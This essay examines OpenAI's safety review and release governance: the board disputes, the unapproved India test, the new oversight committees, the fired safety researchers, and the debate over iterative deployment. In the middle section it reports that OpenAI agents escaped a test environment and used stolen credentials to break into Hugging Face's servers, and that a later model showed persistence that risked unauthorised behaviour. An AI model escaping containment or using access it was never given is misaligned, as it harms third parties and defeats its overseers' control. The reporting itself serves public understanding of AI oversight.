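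This gap arose because the panel's thresholds were based on what a model could do, while ChatGPT's new risks came mainly from how many people could use it and how freely. A GPT-3.5 model below the threshold in the API would still be below it on a public website. Microsoft had its own second review for models built into products, but ChatGPT was OpenAI's product.

Even a full review might have missed a lot. Toner testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry" and that there is no clear-cut way to test them for safety. She said the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

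### Approvals that were missing

In late 2022, around the time of ChatGPT's launch, Altman assured the directors that the Deployment Safety Board had approved three controversial additions to GPT-4. Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that Toner asked for proof and found that the panel had approved only one.

Altman may have been mistaken rather than lying, and the story does not show that OpenAI released anything without approval. It suggests that the panel kept good enough records for a director to check his claim. But the claim was checked only because Toner asked. If she had accepted his word, the directors would have discussed GPT-4 believing that the panel had approved features it had not.

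Others made similar complaints about later events. Murati testified that Altman had claimed a new model needed no review. In 2024, according to Farrow and Marantz, Altman told staff that safety teams had been "looped in" on a plan to raise trillions of dollars for chips, and Leike then urged him not to suggest falsely that those teams had approved it. Because different people described these separate occasions, innocent misunderstanding is less likely to explain them all. Schizer told the jury that the board could not accept Altman's conduct if he had released a model without a required review and misled others about it, even if the model turned out to be safe.

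In the second episode, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India in 2022, before the panel had approved it. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, summarising Farrow and Marantz, says OpenAI had advised against the test but Microsoft went ahead. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, at first denied that the test had used GPT-4, but the company later confirmed it. An early sign of the test came in February 2023, when Fortune (2023) reported that users in India seemed to have encountered Bing's chatbot months before.

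McCauley heard about the test by chance, when an employee stopped her as she was leaving a meeting and asked if she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had spent many hours briefing the board without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said the breach was "kind of completely ignored". TechCrunch lists the breach among the red flags that led the board to remove Altman.

Rosie Campbell, the former safety employee who testified for Musk's side, did not think the model had posed a huge risk. She objected because she thought OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". The test may have done little harm and still have exposed a serious weakness in the review. OpenAI shared the weights of its strongest models with Microsoft, so it had no simple technical way to make Microsoft wait. The two companies had agreed to require the panel's approval,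 and no public account describes a penalty when Microsoft ignored that requirement.

### Who can stop a release now

OpenAI has since created more formal powers over releases. In December 2023 it published a plan that let the board reverse executives' safety decisions, according to Reuters' *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023). It also created a Safety Advisory Group and, in 2024, a Safety and Security Committee.

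| Body | Members | Role in a release |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Staff from across the company | Reviews reports on a model's capabilities and makes recommendations |
| Company leadership | Executives | Makes the final decision |
| Board of directors | Directors | Oversees the executives' decisions and can reverse them |
| Safety and Security Committee | Four directors | Can halt a release it finds unsafe |

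Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee, which Altman left in 2024. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that in October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware made the committee's oversight a central part of their agreements to let OpenAI restructure as a more conventional business. OpenAI promised to put safety decisions before financial considerations. Kolter sits on the nonprofit's board, and he is entitled to attend every meeting of the company's board and to receive the safety information it gets. His right to that information addresses McCauley's complaint fairly directly.

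Kolter described the committee's authority in milder terms, saying it could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He would not say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group that has often criticised OpenAI, told O'Brien that the commitments could be a "really big deal" or just "words on paper". Outsiders could tell which only if they knew of a release that executives wanted and the committee held back.

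There is better evidence that safety concerns now delay launches. Brockman said in September 2026 that they had delayed some. On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns its researchers had raised, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. This counts as a delay on the scale of staff influence, because a release was planned and staff stated an objection. No public document shows such a delay for GPT-3, InstructGPT or ChatGPT.

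But OpenAI was also under unusual pressure. In July it had disclosed that a group of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a test environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped. OpenAI announced the Astra delay a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Its researchers may have been more persuasive because OpenAI's executives already had strong reasons to appear careful.

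The Hugging Face break-in also happened during testing, before there was a release to halt. The Deployment Safety Board's remit would not have covered it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also covers severe harm from developing and storing a model, not only from using and deploying it.

### Three dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI brought in to examine the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

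On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they said they had acted within the company's norms at the time and that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to avoid changes that make models harder to monitor, set clear rules for working with outside safety groups, and keep its promise to give outside auditors a place inside the company.

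Each gave a different account of why they were dismissed. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job. Balesni said OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations, implying that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. He believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. Wang said she was fired for accessing an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting and had asked for it to be removed, but the IT department had not done so. By her account, she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

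OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three employees "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement quoted by Chan (2026) in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told NPR that each employee had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes an internal memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The memo strongly endorsed the three employees' recommendations, and OpenAI said it remained committed to outside evaluation. METR declined to comment.

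OpenAI has not published the specific violations, so outsiders cannot check its account. The former employees have an interest in presenting their conduct favourably. They wrote in their letter that OpenAI was still developing its policies while the Hugging Face investigation was under way. That makes it more plausible that Korbak made an honest mistake, but also harder to rule out that he broke a rule. The dismissals could have frightened colleagues even if OpenAI had valid grounds for all three.

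Such fear would weaken the new committee, which can ask for a delay only if it learns of a danger. Kolter has a formal right to information, but much of it has to come from the company he oversees. McCauley learned about India only because an employee was willing to stop her after a meeting.

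## Weighing the case for early release

Many of OpenAI's safety staff wanted the company to release its models. Brundage, Agarwal, Adler, Leike and four colleagues wrote in March 2022 that OpenAI had learned much more about safety and misuse by giving customers access than it could have learned from research. In this approach, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment, the company releases gradually stronger models, studies how people use each one, and applies what it learns to the next. A safety researcher who accepts this reasoning can still oppose a particular launch, but she will also see a danger in keeping models private, because their faults stay hidden and the public later gets a much stronger model without any experience with weaker ones.

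### Four premises

The argument depends on four claims:

1. **Limited foresight.** A laboratory cannot predict all the harm a model will do. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, said OpenAI could not anticipate "every beneficial use, potential abuse, or failure of the technology".
2. **Affordable mistakes.** Early models are weak enough that the company can correct its errors before they do serious damage.
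3. **Time to adapt.** People and institutions need experience with AI before it becomes very powerful.
4. **Lessons that carry over.** What a company learns from a weak model helps it make a stronger one safe.

If the stakes are high, the first serious mistake may be impossible to undo. If the lessons from a release don't apply to later ones, OpenAI has exposed people to harm and learned little of use. The argument that the public needs time to adapt depends less on the others, since a release could prepare people even if OpenAI learned nothing from it.

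### How the premises fared with GPT-3 and ChatGPT

The record strongly supports the claim about foresight. Customers abused GPT-3 in ways OpenAI's staff had not expected, and outside developers were better than OpenAI's researchers at getting it to write software. But ChatGPT's makers knew before the launch that it gave false answers and that users could get around its refusals, so they did not need a public release to discover either fault.

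Limited foresight is also a reason to admit some outsiders, though not necessarily everyone. Suppose a chatbot has a fault that appears once in 10,000 conversations, and each user has 25 conversations. With 400 users, there is about a 63% chance that the fault appears at all. With 50,000 users, it should appear about 125 times, which is enough to study. A million users would produce about 2,500 cases, and the company would learn nothing new from most of them. The larger release would mainly help the company find much rarer faults, or faults triggered by people who behave differently from those it invites.

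In the March 2022 post, OpenAI staff wrote that they wanted to learn "at small scale" before larger launches. Altman told the Senate that OpenAI released its systems to "gradually larger groups of people". That describes GPT-3 and DALL·E 2 well, but not ChatGPT, which anyone in a supported country could use on the first day.

OpenAI could recover from most of its mistakes with GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which is what matters to people who fear a catastrophe. The abuse it found was sometimes vile, but it could close accounts and change its rules, partly because the models were weak and partly because it had kept the weights. In 2024, OpenAI reported that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi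 Mowshowitz therefore distinguishes open from closed iterative deployment, and argues that a company can responsibly move much faster when it can withdraw the model.

However, most of the harm from OpenAI's mistakes fell on other people. When a scam succeeds, for example, the victim loses money and the company learns from it. Some harms also break no rule and trigger no filter. The March 2022 post gives the example of fully automated copywriting, which can benefit the people who sell it while making the information everyone else reads worse. The post also said that the models' effects on jobs might already be significant, but that OpenAI lacked a good understanding of the net effect. Iterative deployment works best on harms that somebody notices and reports, so even an excellent monitoring team could have missed these.

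ChatGPT did far more than GPT-3 to make the public think about AI. Karen Hao told Hendrix that policymakers had barely been thinking about AI before ChatGPT. So for two and a half years, OpenAI's early releases had given governments little warning. Most people who had used GPT-3 had done so inside someone else's product. Altman argued in his testimony that first-hand experience of tools such as ChatGPT had helped bring people into the discussion, and the contrast between the API and ChatGPT supports him.

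Launching ChatGPT first gave the public only about 15 weeks of extra warning and practice, though, because OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. A release can also bring powerful AI closer, which offsets some of the time gained. If ChatGPT brought AGI forward by one to four weeks, as Christiano guessed, the public still gained time. If Habryka's 8 to 16 weeks is right, it gained little or none. A week lost shortly before AGI would also matter more than a week of practice in 2022 if the most useful safety work happens near the end.

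There is decent evidence that lessons carried over between these models. OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly on the data it had collected for InstructGPT, and customers' text greatly improved its moderation classifier. Altman said GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content and 40% more likely to produce factual content. But OpenAI had also spent more than six months testing GPT-4 and hired outside experts to attack it, so these figures don't show how much of the improvement came from releasing the earlier model.

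### What a release does to competitors

A company can learn from its own release and still make everyone less safe, if the release pushes other companies to launch before they are ready. None of the four premises addresses this risk, which is the main objection to ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI had made a version of this objection in its Charter.

Competitors did react quickly. Axios' *In AI arms race, ethics may be the first casualty* reported in January 2023 that Google had declared a "code red" to ship AI projects more aggressively. According to a company presentation that The New York Times reviewed, Google created a "Green Lane" to get faster approval from the employees who check products for fairness and ethics. It also planned to let development teams do some of the reviews and to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept. Soon afterwards it showed its chatbot, Bard, to the public. ITPro's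 *Google's latest warning over generative AI shows that ChatGPT has it cornered* noted that Bard had already given false information in Google's own publicity, when only chosen testers could use it.

The evidence about Meta is weaker. Axios predicted that ChatGPT could make companies such as Google and Meta less restrained, but Meta had already released its science chatbot Galactica and withdrawn it after three days of criticism. Meta was evidently willing to launch something unreliable before it had ChatGPT to compete with.

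The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes OpenAI's concern about "acceleration risk", the danger that an AI race could lower safety standards, spread bad habits and bring powerful AI sooner. OpenAI gave this as one reason it spent six months on safety work before launching GPT-4. It also asked expert forecasters how different ways of launching the model would affect the race. They predicted that a quieter announcement than GPT-3's would reduce acceleration, as would waiting another six months, which OpenAI did not do.

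In the same report, OpenAI acknowledges that "recent deployments" had shown the limits of a quiet announcement, especially when a new ability is easy for people to use. It almost certainly had ChatGPT in mind. The admission is valuable because OpenAI had nothing to gain from it. Oddly, OpenAI launched ChatGPT while it was holding back GPT-4 partly to avoid a race.

### *Decoding Intentions*

In October 2023 Helen Toner, an OpenAI director, made the objection in public in *Decoding Intentions*, a paper she wrote with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels. CSET, the Georgetown research group where she worked, published it. Most of the paper is about how governments and companies can convince others that they mean what they say. *Decoding Intentions* recommends costly signals, which are statements or actions that would harm the sender if it failed to follow through. For example, a company might invest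 heavily in test facilities or make a public promise that would be embarrassing to break.

One of the paper's three case studies, on language models, covers OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a long public account of the model's risks and how OpenAI had tested it. Researchers liked the card, but Toner and her co-authors thought it had failed as a broader signal that OpenAI cared about safety, because the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. They wrote that the launch created urgency inside large technology companies, which then tried to speed up or get around their own safety and ethics reviews. They cited Google's fast track, and found the result strikingly similar to the "race-to-the-bottom dynamics" that OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid.

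They contrasted this with Anthropic, which had held back Claude until another company released a similarly capable product. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* quotes their judgement that Anthropic had shown it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT "appeared to spur". Holding Claude back was a costly signal because Anthropic gave up possible revenue.

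Google's fast track is good evidence that a competitor loosened its checks in response to ChatGPT. The paper does not establish that a dangerous product got through as a result, or how much later Google would have made the same changes if OpenAI had waited. In fairness to OpenAI, the paper also notes that GPT-3.5 was already in wide use, which was presumably why OpenAI had not thought ChatGPT needed such detailed testing.

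In an email seen by The New York Times and quoted by Futurism, Altman said he had reprimanded Toner over the paper and that it endangered OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. Toner defended the paper as academic analysis. Altman then tried to remove her from the board, according to The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Sought to Oust OpenAI Board Member Before Firing*.

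According to The Decoder's summary of a New Yorker article, a source told its writer, Charles Duhigg, that Altman spoke to the directors one at a time and misrepresented some of them as supporting her removal. The source said the directors found out when they compared notes. Altman reportedly conceded that he had been "ham-fisted" but denied being manipulative. The directors dismissed him that November.

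In the passages that have become public, Altman complained about the damage the paper would do but did not dispute what it said about ChatGPT. A chief executive can reasonably object when a director praises a competitor in print during a government investigation. But Toner's job as a director was to hold OpenAI to its mission, and the company's Charter described a race as a threat to that mission. If she risked her seat by describing one, a member of the safety staff with less protection would have had good reason to keep quiet.

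### The replies

OpenAI's defenders can correctly answer that its competitors were building chatbots anyway. DeepMind had Sparrow, Meta had released two systems, and Anthropic had Claude. In a February 2026 podcast reported by NDTV, Dario Amodei confirmed that an early version of Claude existed before ChatGPT. He said Anthropic had feared that releasing it would start an arms race and leave too little time to build such systems safely.

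The reply is weaker than it seems, because the objection is to releasing chatbots, not building them. Anthropic had a chatbot and kept it private. Google had the researchers and the computing power, but declared its emergency only after ChatGPT succeeded. ChatGPT changed how soon companies thought they had to release such systems to the public, and how much checking they were willing to do first.

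Still, somebody would probably have released a chatbot like ChatGPT before long. Amodei called Anthropic's decision to delay Claude "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. In an interview quoted by the AI news site Transformer, he described the delay as a "one-off" and said such restraint was "not sustainable". He has an interest in presenting Anthropic as the careful company, so his admission that it could not keep waiting is more convincing than his account of its motives. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. ChatGPT probably brought the race forward by months, perhaps a year, rather than creating it.

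Defenders also point out that public attention brought regulation. Within a year of the launch, the United States had an executive order on AI and Britain had organised an international summit on AI safety, for which OpenAI and Microsoft explained their joint review board. Either seems unlikely to have happened so soon if GPT-3.5 had remained available only through the API. But the attention may also have given OpenAI influence over the rules. Hao told Hendrix that policymakers were relying heavily on the companies for advice, and on OpenAI in particular, while treating workers and civil society groups as secondary.

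Attention had a different effect in China. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) found that in the period after ChatGPT's release, China prioritized economic stimulus and regulatory flexibility so that its companies could catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. So the launch encouraged tighter rules in some countries and looser rules in China, and people who worry about a race should care about the country with the loosest rules.

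The claim about safety funding is the hardest to assess. Funding linked to effective altruism had already grown sharply by 2021, so ChatGPT may have added to the growth but did not start it. Any increase also has to be compared with the much larger sums that companies and investors then put into building more capable models.

### The argument over GPT-2

In 2025, OpenAI reinterpreted its own history and returned to the case for early release in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company said it used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden jump, but now expects it to come gradually through a series of increasingly useful systems. If AGI comes suddenly, OpenAI argues, developers can only practise for it by treating today's systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", which is "the approach we took for GPT‑2". If AGI comes gradually, it argues, "deployment aids rather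 than opposes safety".

Mowshowitz quotes a slightly different version, in which OpenAI had treated GPT-2 with "a level of caution disproportionate" to its apparent power. OpenAI may have reworded the sentence soon after publishing it. The two versions mean almost the same thing, and both imply that OpenAI's caution in 2019 was based on a mistaken view.

Brundage had taken part in the GPT-2 decision and had left OpenAI by the time the post appeared. In his reply, reported in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), he wrote that the GPT-2 release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it, because OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one. He added that none of this had depended on thinking that AGI would arrive suddenly.

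The documents fit Brundage's account better. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 because it feared misuse such as spam and phishing, which a person can worry about while expecting AI to improve gradually. In 2024, a year before the disputed post, OpenAI described GPT-2 to a US government agency as a "staged release". Some of its staff may well have expected a sudden jump too, but OpenAI's public reasons didn't depend on that expectation.

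Brundage cared about the history because of its implications for later releases. He thought the post treated concerns as alarmist unless there was "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers", and called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment. Mowshowitz notes that critics wanted OpenAI to publish GPT-2's full weights at once, before anyone knew the model would turn out to be nearly harmless. Releasing it in stages gave OpenAI a way to find out while it could still stop.

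OpenAI also calls ChatGPT a "Rorschach test" in its post, because people who expected sudden progress saw the launch as a setback for safety, while those who expected gradual progress saw it as a chance to learn. This leaves out the objection about competitors. Mowshowitz describes ChatGPT as a "starting gun" for spending on AI, and observes that this effect has little to do with whether progress is gradual. Someone could therefore agree with OpenAI about how AGI will arrive and still think the launch did more harm than good.

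### Which models the argument fits

The record gives good support for iterative deployment when a model is only a little stronger than the one before, runs on the developer's own servers, reaches users in stages, and cannot do much irreversible harm. The private beta of GPT-3 came fairly close to meeting these conditions, although the jump from GPT-2 was large. InstructGPT came closer, since customers could try it for a year before it became the default. ChatGPT used a familiar model, but OpenAI skipped the staged release and shocked its competitors.

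In a footnote to their March 2022 post, the safety staff wrote that the same approach would not necessarily suit "all possible AI systems", and that some models would benefit more than others from study before release. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models often and changes little between them. He doubted that OpenAI's future systems would be so similar to its earlier ones. OpenAI partly agrees, warning in its 2025 post that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

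A recent example supports both sides. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company gave some of its own staff a model built to work on tasks for a long time. The model failed in new ways that existing tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. It then built tests from the real incidents and found that improving the model's results on them also made the model behave more safely in use. OpenAI concluded that the experience reinforced the value of iterative deployment, and the experience does confirm that laboratory tests miss things. But the tests that missed these failures had been designed around earlier models, and OpenAI found the failures through a limited trial among employees, without a public launch.

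The claim that mistakes are tolerable is weakest for the most powerful models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, argues in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* that if superintelligence has a decent chance of killing everyone, developers should wait until they know how to avoid that. Nobody could have used GPT-3 to kill everyone, so the objection hardly applies to its release, but it is a strong reason not to treat GPT-3 as proof that the same method will always work.

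OpenAI said in a 2025 post that it may have to restrict some future models to trusted users. By April 2026, leading developers were increasingly limiting access to their most capable systems because of their capabilities in cybersecurity and biology, according to a TIME article summarised in CSET's *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal* (2026). Mowshowitz approves of iterative deployment only when a company also uses it to learn when to stop. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it had not said what would make it stop.
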